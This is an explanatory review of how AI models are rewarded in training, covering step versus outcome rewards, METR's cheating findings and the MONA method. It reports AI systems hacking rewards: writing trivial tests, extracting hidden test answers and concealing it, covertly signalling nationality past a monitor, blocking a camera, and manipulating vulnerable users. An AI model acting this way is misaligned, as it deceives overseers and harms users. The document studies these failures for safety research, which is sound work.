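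Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, in that they approved of harmful replies to personal problems, an assistant given a short description of each user's character learned to encourage harm in that group and to give everyone else sensible advice. Average scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not reveal the change.

Filtering the training data only partly worked. In the booking setting, a second language model removed conversations that it classified as harmful. The assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead discouraged people from booking at all, which was harder for the filter to detect. Adding safety examples improved the model's scores on safety tests, but even when these examples made up three quarters of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful replies to personal problems.

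Williams and colleagues instructed some simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment cannot measure how many real users would do the same. It does show that a model will learn during training to identify such users if they exist. The same behaviours appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### What the teacher now has to judge

A teacher who rates where a conversation leads has to know which futures are plausible. CollabLLM simulates only three futures per reply, so it can easily miss uncommon harms. If a reply harms one user in ten, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one of three independent samples will show the harm (1 − 0.9³). If it harms one in fifty, the lowest share of vulnerable users in the manipulation experiments, the chance is about 6 per cent, and a teacher could approve the reply many times before seeing anything wrong.

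She also has to judge whether the simulator is accurate. CollabLLM instructed its simulated users to make vague requests at first and give little detail. Clarifying questions will look valuable when users always have more to reveal, which might explain why the trained assistant asked too often. Designers could check this by comparing simulated and real users' replies to the same question.

Then she has to predict her own later satisfaction, or wait for it. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error when the teacher sees only the first N steps of the consequences. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, her comparison of two interactions can be wrong by at most

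γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ)

With N = 40, this is 0.13 out of a largest possible return of 10 when γ = 0.9, and 66 out of 100 when γ = 0.99. Hindsight over a fixed period therefore works well for consequences that arrive soon, but guarantees little when a user cares about the distant future.

Finally, the teacher has to decide whether the assistant caused the result. A student may do well after a lesson because she already knew the subject. CollabLLM handles this in simulation by trying different replies from the same point in the conversation, so differences in the outcome come from the reply, apart from sampling noise. A real user has only one of those conversations. Randomly assigning people to assistants, as in the shopping study, measures the average effect but not whether a particular reply helped a particular person.

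An assistant can also satisfy users without helping them. In the risky-action setting, simulated users who followed the assistant's harmful advice had a good experience and tended to rate its later replies more highly. They gave these ratings after acting, so they had some hindsight, but no harm had appeared yet. An assistant trained on outcomes can also learn to arrange what the teacher will see, which is multi-step reward hacking of the kind MONA is meant to prevent. To detect either problem, the teacher would need evidence that the assistant could not influence, such as the television's actual resolution, and a reason to believe that this evidence covers what matters to the user.

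## Marking each step or only the result: mathematics and long coding tasks

A mathematics problem usually has a known correct answer, which is evidence that the model cannot influence. A designer can use outcome reward, comparing the model's final answer with the known one and giving a single reward for the whole solution. In step-level reward, a teacher reads the solution and marks every line. Her marks show where the solution went wrong, but she has to understand each line to mark it.

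### Ten thousand marks on school arithmetic

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model's answer, 12, is correct, so outcome reward gives the solution full marks, even though one line reads "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day".

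Uesato and colleagues measured the share of wrong final answers on grade-school word problems, and the share of right answers reached with at least one faulty step.

To collect step labels, the researchers showed people the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to find the first major mistake in the model's solution. A step counted as a major mistake if it was false, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. The researchers labelled every step before the mistake "correct", and the mistake and every step after it "incorrect". Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the qualifying test, and the researchers later dropped the labels of four people who disagreed with the others too often. This left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

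Uesato and colleagues used the labels to train a reward model to predict whether the steps so far were correct. A second reward model learned only from final answers and predicted, after each step, whether the solution would end correctly. They used both models to choose among 96 finished solutions to each problem and to train the solver. When they trained it with the step-labelled model, they treated each step as its own episode, which made each choice of step myopic. The solver proposed 96 possible next steps, and the program kept the one with the highest score and continued from there. The solver then learned to imitate the result.

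| How the solver learned | How the program chose a solution | Wrong answers (%) | Faulty steps behind right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From final answers, with five worked examples in its prompt | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| The same | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| By imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| The same | Answer-trained reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
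| The same | Step-trained reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Imitation, then the answer-trained model's scores | Answer-trained reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then the step-trained model's scores | Step-trained reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Training on final answers alone produced almost as many right answers as imitating human solutions, but more of those answers rested on faulty steps. The human step labels themselves made surprisingly little difference. In the last four rows, the two reward models gave nearly the same results, although one had never seen a step label. (The step-trained model started from the other's weights, so it had learned from final answers too.)

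Uesato and colleagues found that the answer-trained model's predictions agreed with people's step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77 per cent. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that the finding may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. In other fields, bad behaviour can help produce a good result, as false assurances did for the shopping assistant.

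The figures for faulty steps are also rough, because annotators disagreed about them even though the solutions were only a few lines of school arithmetic. They agreed 92 per cent of the time when looking for the first mistake in the training solutions, and 87 per cent when judging whether all the reasoning behind a right answer was sound. For the second judgement, Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was only 0.34. For the solver in the top row, the share of faulty solutions was 7.9 per cent if both annotators had to object and 31.7 per cent if one was enough.

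*LeanPRM* (2026) credits Lightman and colleagues with scaling up human step labels in 2023. They collected 800,000 labels, about 80 times as many as Uesato and colleagues, on much harder problems. They used the labels to train a reward model, which then chose among finished solutions. With this model choosing, the solver got 78 per cent of a representative set of test problems right, and step labels clearly worked better than final-answer labels. Either the harder problems or the larger number of labels could explain why step labels improved final answers in this study but barely did in Uesato and colleagues' study.

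### A proof that goes in a circle

A step can be valid without being useful. Suppose a model has to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, and writes:

1. n² + n = (n + 1)² − (n + 1).
2. Let m = n + 1. The expression is then m² − m.
3. m² − m = (m − 1)² + (m − 1).
4. Since m − 1 = n, this equals n² + n.

The fourth line returns to the expression in the first. A teacher following Uesato and colleagues' instructions would find no major mistake, because every line is true and the model can still reach a correct proof without undoing anything. The useful step would have been n² + n = n(n + 1), because one of two consecutive numbers is always even, so their product is even.

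To mark a line's usefulness, the teacher has to estimate how much it improves the chance of finishing the proof. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) defines a step's reward similarly, as its advantage, which is the chance of reaching a correct answer after the step minus the chance before it. The table applies this definition to the proof, with invented chances for two solvers who might take over at each point.

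| Line | Valid? | Average solver's chance, before and after | Progress | Expert's chance, before and after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.40, 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.35, 0.35 | 0 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.35, 0.35 | 0 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.35, 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0 |
| n(n + 1) instead of line 1 | Yes | 0.40, 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0 |

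If each valid line earns 1, the circle is a positive circuit, and a model that maximizes its total marks can earn 4 per lap without ever finishing. A myopic model does little better, because factoring and continuing around the circle earn the same immediate mark. Marking each step does not by itself make training myopic, because the model may still take later marks into account. If marks are given for progress instead, the circle totals 0 and factoring immediately earns 0.50, so both models would factor.

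The table also shows why the teacher's choice of solver matters when estimating the chance of success. An expert could finish the proof from any of these lines, so her chances hardly change and every step looks equally good. Setlur and colleagues make the same point with a step that only restates the question. A very weak solver is no more useful, because it fails from every line. Setlur and colleagues found that the most informative solver differs from the one being trained, and can even be weaker. Using the trained solver's own chances adds nothing during training, because a standard algorithm already works out from the final result how much each step changes them.

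Marking a step by the chance of success after it, without subtracting the chance before it, would also mislead, because the step gets credit for earlier work. In one of Setlur and colleagues' examples, a search that uses such marks keeps a step that lowers the chance by 0.05, because that step starts from a promising position, and discards one that raises the chance by 0.20. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, notes that a step-level model can act as either a value model or a reward model, so two systems with the same name may measure different things.

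A mark for usefulness is therefore foresight feedback, and the teacher may misjudge an unfamiliar line of reasoning. Similarly, when Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to correct a faulty step, some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution even when the model had been following a different but valid approach.

Setlur and colleagues argue that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to an answer. A teacher who marks each step only for validity would train the model to stop exploring in this way.

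### Replacing the teacher with sampled continuations

People no longer supply most of these judgements. To label a step, a program can have a model continue from it several times and compare the final answers with the known one. If six of eight continuations reach the correct answer, the step scores 0.75. This replaces the teacher's guess about the future with a measurement, much as simulated conversations did for chat assistants, but it works only where the result of each continuation can be checked. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) produced 1.5 million step labels this way, nearly twice as many as Lightman and colleagues had collected from people.

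According to Setlur and colleagues, earlier reward models trained on automatic labels had improved on outcome reward models by only 1 to 2 per cent in reinforcement learning. Their method added marks for progress to the outcome reward. On Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, it raised accuracy by more than 6 per cent over an outcome reward model and needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples. The experiments support rewarding progress, but no person marked any step, so they don't show that a human teacher could estimate progress.

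Training on step marks can also go wrong in ways that resemble the circular proof. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for matching critiques written by people. Late in training, the model repeated the same critique over and over. Its responses became very long, and its critique reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then instructed the scoring model to check for repetition first.

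### Why DeepSeek rewarded only the result

The Chinese company DeepSeek used outcome rewards to train the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with the correct one. For programming problems, a program ran the model's code on a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but nothing judged the reasoning itself. Neither people nor learned reward models marked the mathematics or the code.

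For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and the algorithm gave each one an advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

Ignoring the format reward, suppose four of the 16 responses are right and earn 1, and the other twelve are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The advantage applies to the whole response, so a restated question and the decisive idea in the same solution get equal credit, and only many more samples can distinguish their contributions. If all 16 responses are wrong, their rewards are equal and the question provides no training signal about accuracy.

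Despite this crude division of credit, an early version called DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition. Its responses also grew longer during training, as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. DeepSeek had left the reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesised that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

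DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen that they are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them is expensive. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the company tried step-level models early in the project and dropped them. It was hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct.

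DeepSeek used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, where no program can check the answer. Another DeepSeek model, not people, judged the 66,000 pairs of responses used to train the helpfulness model. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

DeepSeek's experience and Setlur and colleagues' gains are compatible, since a reward model can help for a while before the solver learns to exploit it. According to *VeriGate* (2026), outcome rewards are sparse but reliable if the check is trustworthy, while step-level reward models give more detailed feedback but can be biased or exploited. *VeriGate* aims to combine them without giving up the reliability of the outcome check.

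### When a model marks the proof

Checking the answer can't assess the proof about n² + n, because the question already states the result, so the argument itself has to be read. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains one model to find faults in whole proofs and uses its judgements to train the model that writes them. A second check, called meta-verification, largely removes faults that the first model reports but that aren't in the proof. Like an outcome reward, the reward comes only when the proof is complete, but the judge has to follow the steps to assign it. Because the judge is also a model, the writer could learn to exploit any fault that the judge regularly misses.

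Models are still imperfect at this kind of marking. *PRMBench* (2025) tested them on 6,216 solutions with 83,456 step labels. Language models helped produce this data, and people filtered it. The paper found that step-level reward models could detect some types of error but had much room for improvement. Stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are probably out of date.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that once its model judge had marked one step as wrong, it became more likely to mark later steps as wrong too. This weakness matters more as work gets longer, because a false alarm near the beginning could make the marks for all later steps unreliable.

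Even without this effect, small errors accumulate. Suppose a judge marks 99 per cent of steps correctly and its errors are independent. It has a 94 per cent chance of marking every step of a six-step solution correctly, but less than a 1 per cent chance of doing so for a 500-step programming task. Training can tolerate some random errors, but it tolerates systematic ones less well because the solver can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates.

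### Tests that a program can pass without doing the work

In a long task, an agent might spend hours reading files, editing code and running programs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that it is harder to tell whether a single action is correct in such tasks than in mathematics, so designers have to estimate correctness from the eventual outcome. For example, whether opening a file was the right step depends on how the agent uses what it finds. The paper proposes automatic checks on each operation, such as whether its output has the declared form. These checks need no human labels, but they only test validity, so an agent could pass them all without making progress.

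Developers can instead test the finished program, but the tests then have to capture everything they want. *Kevin* (2025) trained models to write fast code for graphics processors and rewarded them automatically. A smaller model often copied or called the existing reference code instead of writing its own. A stronger one, asked to combine several operations into one efficient program, combined only the simple ones and left the part worth optimising unchanged. The researchers then added stricter checks that gave such programs a reward of 0.

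They explain that cheating spreads fastest when the task is too hard for the model, because cheating may then be the only way to earn any reward. Under DeepSeek's formula, if one of 16 responses earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful response has an advantage of 3.87, more than twice what each successful response gets when four succeed. The algorithm gives this extra weight whether the model solved the problem or cheated.

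### One model, eleven hours or 270

Cheating also makes long tasks hard to mark when the marks aren't used for training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person an estimated eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

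In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted detected cheating | Estimated time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
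|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As success | More than 270 | Not given |

The estimate changes by a factor of more than 20, although the model's work is the same in every row. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

The spread doesn't measure how often markers make mistakes. With only 31 very long tasks, a few changed marks can change the estimate a lot, and the highest figure is far above the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The evaluation didn't compare human markers with one another, so we can't tell from it how accurately a person would judge a day's work.

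METR could not settle the mark from a successful result alone. It also had to find out how the model had reached the result and decide whether the method was allowed. Even METR's usual rule depends on detection, because a cheat that nobody notices still counts as a success, and METR observed that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. A developer who used such tasks for training would face the same problem with more serious consequences, because an undetected exploit would earn full reward and the model would learn to repeat it.

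## Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval: MONA

An agent that works for hours can spread an exploit over several actions, none of which looks wrong by itself. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method intended to avoid rewarding such plans even when nobody notices them.

The MONA paper distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. Single-step reward hacking needs only one undesired action, such as telling a user what she wants to hear. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough without the others, such as weakening a test and later exploiting the weakness. A step ends whenever the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment.

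### What the agent maximises

When an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning chooses its first action, it maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A MONA agent maximises

r₀ + F₀

Here F₀ is the non-myopic approval, the teacher's forecast of the action's later benefits. At the next step the agent maximises r₁ + F₁ in the same way.

Suppose an agent has to write tests for a program and then write the program. The teacher rates the tests, and the reward for the program is the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passes. The figures are invented, and γ = 1.

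| Tests the agent writes | Approval of the tests | Reward for the program | Total under ordinary training | What MONA counts for the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the second step easy, whereas MONA favours thorough ones. The teacher doesn't have to realise that trivial tests would let a bad program pass, as long as she finds them slightly less useful than thorough ones. If she rated both kinds 0.9, MONA would favour neither, and the outcome would depend on which kind the agent already tended to write.

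Both agents in this example receive a mark for each step, but only the ordinary agent adds the marks up. David Lindner, a co-author of the MONA paper, told Filan (2025) in a podcast interview that some people had used "process supervision" to mean what MONA does. The term now usually means rewarding individual steps while still training the agent to maximise the sum of those rewards.

Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it directly could increase the quantity the agent maximises. An ordinary agent choosing an action has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate state, reward and approval. The MONA agent therefore still has an incentive to make the teacher believe that an action will turn out well, but not to set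 up a later reward.

### Approval-directed agents and TAMER

In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take the action their overseer would approve of most, instead of the one they expect to lead to the best outcome. Lindner told Filan that Christiano's essay contained many of the relevant ideas, and that MONA was a specific formulation for agents based on language models.

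TAMER also combined a myopic agent with a teacher who looks ahead. Knox and Stone chose this combination because agents learned well with it, whereas MONA is meant to limit what an agent can learn.

This limit is looser than the one imitation would impose. If the approval for an action is the value of the next state under an expert's policy, then r₀ + F₀ is the expert's action value. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent maximising this value does at least as well as the expert on the task's reward from every state. It can do better because it takes the available action with the highest value, which may not be the one the expert would have chosen.

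But if the approval equals the value of the next state under the best possible policy for a flawed reward, MONA finds the same policy as ordinary training, including any hacks. MONA is safer only when the teacher's forecasts leave out the gains from hacking.

### Tests that the agent writes for itself

In the first of three experiments, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash received programming problems written in plain language. For each problem, it first wrote ten tests. A language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. Gemini then wrote a program. Its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a penalty for long code.

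Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list of numbers, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent used Python's standard sorting function. Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method. The ordinary agents earned more of the reward used in training, but the MONA agents' programs did better on tests the researchers had kept separate.

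The model already solved such problems well, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They believe this subtly affected what the model explored and learned.

Filan asked why MONA did not also produce trivial tests, since trivial tests can be correct. Lindner answered that the rater was probably somewhat biased towards comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not tried a rater that judged correctness alone. The experiment therefore shows that a vague sense of what makes a good test can be enough, but not that MONA works when the approver has none.

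### Loan decisions

In the second experiment, the same model assessed invented applications for a $5,000 loan. It first summarised each application, and a monitor, another language model, deducted reward for any reference to nationality. The agent then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on its own summary.

Farquhar and colleagues deliberately biased the data. Nationality matched the label in every application, while the applicant's cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) matched it in 70 per cent. A decision that matched the label earned a reward of 1 and any other earned −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

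The MONA agents reached roughly that limit. The ordinary agents exceeded it, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the label the same. This sharply lowered the ordinary agents' scores but not the MONA agents'. The ordinary agents had learned to signal nationality through the wording of their summaries, without ever mentioning it.

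In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still signalled it covertly. The researchers suspect that the model avoided mentioning nationality even before training. The experiment is good evidence that a monitor can miss hidden signals, but it does not show that the monitor's penalty caused the agent to hide them.

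The MONA agent made good decisions even though nothing rewarded it for writing a useful summary. Lindner told Filan that each application contained only about five to ten relevant facts and the summary had no length limit, so the agent could repeat most of them. He expected MONA to do worse with longer applications and a length limit on the summary, unless the approval also covered usefulness.

### Blocking a camera

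The third experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could hack this setup by blocking the camera's view with one box, pushing the other into the hole, and then pushing in the first. With invented figures of 6 steps for one box and 15 for the hack, the intended behaviour earns 0.94 and the hack earns 1.85.

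Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from the best policy for a corrected reward, which gave 1 for the first box and −1 for the second. The approval for a move was the value of the resulting position under that policy. Because this policy would never push in a second box, it gained nothing from a blocked camera. The approver therefore didn't need to recognise the hack to avoid giving it credit.

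The researchers also varied the optimisation horizon. In the M-step version of MONA, the agent adds up the rewards for M steps and then adds the approval at the end. For M = 3, it maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + F

This sum excludes rewards after the third step, whereas a discount factor between 0 and 1 would only shrink them. Those rewards can still affect the sum indirectly, because they influence how the agent will act at the second and third steps.

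With accurate approval, a horizon of one step produced the intended behaviour, and the hack became more common as the horizon grew. The researchers then added random errors to the approval. The agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, which left a narrower range of horizons that avoided both failure and hacking. Lindner told Filan that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still worked, and that the errors had done much less harm than he expected.

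However, he considered random errors fairly harmless because they are unlikely to favour a subtle hack consistently. A teacher who repeatedly overrated the same preparatory step would be more dangerous, but the experiment did not include one.

In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that already blocked the camera every time. After training with MONA, it pushed in one box instead. This shows that MONA can remove a learned hack as well as prevent one, at least in a small grid with accurate approval.

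A fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, gave no useful comparison. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude across auctions, but the agents never learned to collude consistently under either method.

The approval came from language models in the first two of these experiments and from a calculation in the third, not from people.

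### Why simulated outcomes brought the hacking back

A teacher might try to improve her forecast by letting the task run to its end. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. After the agent wrote its summary, a frozen copy of the language model made the decision, and they used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent still optimised one step at a time.

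The agent learned to signal nationality again. The frozen model responded to the wording of the summary, so a summary that led it to the biased label earned more approval. Myopic training had removed the agent's incentive to help its own later step, but the approval rewarded it for steering the frozen model toward the same decision.

The teacher's approval can therefore depend on the outcome to different degrees. The paper describes six possibilities, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

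| Source of the approval | What it asks of the teacher | How hacking can return |
|---|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the task herself | To know a complete way of doing it | Mainly within a single step |
| She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | To see why the step helps, even if she could not do the rest | She may misjudge where the step leads |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or research team, makes the forecast | To make sure the predictor reports problems as well as expected reward | The predictor may foresee a hack and report only the high reward |
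| She finishes the task in a simulator or the real environment | To do the work without being steered by the agent's earlier step | She may complete a hack without realising |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | To judge the simulated result | Any hack that works in the simulator can earn approval |
| The agent finishes the task in the real environment | To observe the final reward and assign credit as ordinary training would | Training is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning |

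The loan test with the frozen model is an example of the fourth row, with a model in place of the teacher. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second row to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often judge a plan that they couldn't have devised or carried out. They have not compared all six rows in a realistic task.

### A learned approver

The camera experiment used a perfect policy to calculate approval, but a designer who had such a policy could just copy it. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the calculation with a learned approver. One classifier estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, another the probability that it was part of a hack, and the approval was the difference between the two.

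Heath also checked the original result against the data the MONA researchers released, but did not repeat their full training runs. The first two rows come from those data.

| Training | Reward hacking (%) | Intended behaviour (%) | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 7.7 | About 1 million |
| MONA with calculated approval | 0 | 99.9 | About 1 million |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0 | 11.9 | 1,536 |

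The bottom row is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that rarely completes the task also has few chances to hack it. This agent received less than 0.2 per cent of the original training, and none of Heath's learned-approval runs exceeded 3,072 steps. Longer training might have produced the intended behaviour or the hack. Heath presents the runs as a pilot. Most settings had only one run, and AI agents carried out part of the work.

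The learned approver also needed examples of hacking to train its second classifier, which a designer worried about an undetected hack would not have. A closer test of MONA's promise would be to train the approver only on how useful each move looks to people who have not been told about the camera trick.

### Could the teacher's forecast contain the manipulation?

In 2020 Richard Ngo argued that myopic training does not solve the problem of manipulation. Filan raised one of Ngo's examples with Lindner. An AI writes a book one paragraph at a time, and a teacher rates each paragraph by imagining the book it will lead to. If that book would contain persuasive propaganda for AI, the teacher may approve of the first paragraph because the imagined book persuades her or because she sees that it would sell well. The agent has then earned approval for starting a manipulative plan, although it never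 received the later reward.

Lindner accepted that such a policy could be optimal under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it. The first paragraph would have to receive more approval than an honest alternative before the agent had learned the rest of the plan. He expected the early steps of most hacks to look strange or useless to a person, so training would not reinforce them.

Filan suggested that the danger is greatest when the teacher partly understands what a step will lead to. If she can't see that it leads to high reward, she gives it no credit for that reward, and if she sees exactly how it does so, she can object. The danger comes when she correctly predicts a good-looking result but misses the harmful way the agent would get it.

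For example, an agent might set up a company or a second program to pursue a goal. The teacher may know the plan will probably succeed without knowing how, and approve because she likes the goal. Lindner agreed that her approval then gives the outcome reward in advance, and said the team had no general answer.

A related objection is that the detailed predictions a teacher needs for long projects may also expose her to manipulation. To train an agent to build a rocket, she may need to approve of particular parts months before anyone uses them. If she can forecast the project that precisely, she may also forecast a manipulative message in enough detail to be influenced by it. A vaguer forecast protects her from the manipulation but may not be good enough to teach the task.

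The camera experiment shows that a useful middle range can exist, since noisy approval still taught the agent to push in one box. But it used a tiny grid and random errors. Whether the range exists for rockets, books or companies depends on which mistakes people make when predicting how these will turn out.

### Can ordinary rewards do the same job?

Another objection is that myopic approval and far-sighted reward are mathematically interchangeable. Let M(s,a) be the approval for an action. If s′ is the next state, an ordinary agent can receive the reward

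R = M(s,a) − γ × (the highest M available in s′)

M is then the optimal action value for R, so a far-sighted agent that maximises R has the same best policy as a myopic agent that maximises M.

We can check the formula with the robot beside the door. With γ = 0.9, the action values are 1 for going in, 0.81 for stepping away from the door and 0.9 for stepping back beside it. Going in ends the task, so its reward is 1. The reward for stepping away is 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, and the reward for stepping back is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. The formula therefore recovers a reward of 1 at the door and 0 elsewhere.

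Myopic training therefore does not rule out long-term planning. To predict which action the teacher will approve of, an agent may have to work out where each action leads, just as a far-sighted agent does.

However, the equivalence assumes that the approvals are fixed and that the agent can't influence them. It also doesn't show which signal is safer for people to give. A reward for every berry collected encourages an agent to take over all the land where berries grow. A teacher who judges actions can disapprove when she sees the agent start to do this. She could also subtract reward if she noticed it, so the two sides disagree about which kind of mistake people are more likely to make.

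The dog-training experiments support using approval in simple tasks, because people judged single steps sensibly but gave feedback that created loops a reward-maximising dog would exploit. The experiments don't show that people can judge single steps in a task they barely understand.

Giving approval is also more work than rewarding outcomes. In Go, an ordinary program can learn from who won, but a teacher giving approval has to judge each move. Critics of myopic training therefore expect it to produce less capable agents unless the teacher has a lot of help.

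### How large a step can be

MONA does not protect against a hack that fits into one step. In the programming experiment, an agent could write good tests and then write a program that recognised each test input and printed the expected output. Lindner told Filan that this sometimes happened, more often under ordinary training than under MONA. He said the team suppressed it with the penalty for long code.

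The designer partly controls how long a step is. If an agent works on a research problem for a day and the teacher judges only the result, the whole day is one step, and a hacking plan that takes all day counts as single-step hacking. Lindner suggested stopping the agent after perhaps an hour to judge whether its approach is sound. He would choose the longest step in which the agent could not cause catastrophic harm or set up something irreversible.

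Shorter steps leave the agent less room for hidden plans, but the teacher has to judge more steps. They also make it harder for the agent to discover a good approach that the teacher would recognise only when it was nearly complete.

Lindner described the usual training of chat assistants as "kind of MONA already", since developers optimise a single response. But the assistants that Williams and colleagues trained on single replies were still manipulative, so such training does not guarantee safe behaviour.

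### Good strategies that nobody foresees

A teacher who can't see why a step helps will not approve of it, whether it leads to a hack or a discovery. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to top players, who later judged it brilliant. The researchers say MONA would have had difficulty learning such a move, if it could learn it at all.

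Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example was less damaging than it sounds. Lee and the commentators found the move unusual but took it seriously. A strong amateur might have rated it poorly, but a group of experts with time to discuss it might have approved. He said that looking about ten moves ahead is enough to see that some unfamiliar opening moves work.

He proposed training a Go program on the judgements of another program that plays like a good amateur, and measuring how far the first program surpasses the second. A game of Go has a clear winner, so the test would show how much ability MONA loses when the reward has no flaw. Lindner liked the idea. He was also optimistic about research assistants, because he often recognises good research proposals he would not have thought of.

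### Goals that MONA did not reward

The incentive theorem describes what training rewards, not everything a trained model might do. A language model may already have goals or habits from earlier training. MONA doesn't reward it for pursuing them over many steps, but doesn't necessarily remove them.

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, Carlsmith argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode. He counts training in short episodes as a case of this if it aims to produce long-term optimisation. MONA seems to fit that description when a teacher approves of steps in a long plan, so training on short steps may not prevent such goals.

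A shorter horizon isn't always safer. Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample with two paths of three steps each. Lindner, speaking from memory, told Filan that the rewards were 1, −10 and 100 on one path, and −1, 10 and −100 on the other. The table shows the paths' totals at γ = 1.

| Steps the agent counts | First path | Second path | Path chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | First |
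| 2 | −9 | 9 | Second |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | First |

The agent that looks one step ahead finds the better path by luck. With other rewards, the first step of a hack could look attractive by itself, and a myopic agent would take it without planning the rest. The researchers think such accidents are rare and less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, but they found no general assumptions that would prove this and that they considered satisfactory.

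Developers could also restore the missing incentive by accident. Suppose a company trains twenty agents with MONA and keeps the one that earns the most reward over complete tasks. If one of them hacks the task, the company may keep that agent because of the hack, even though none of the agents were trained on later reward.

### Foresight or hindsight

In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, hindsight exposed false assurances that immediate ratings had rewarded. This result favors feedback based on outcomes, whereas MONA relies on foresight. Farquhar and colleagues reply that a false assurance is a single-step hack, which MONA is not meant to prevent, and that feedback based on outcomes can reintroduce multi-step hacking. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it would be safer to keep foresight and use other methods to help people judge single steps.

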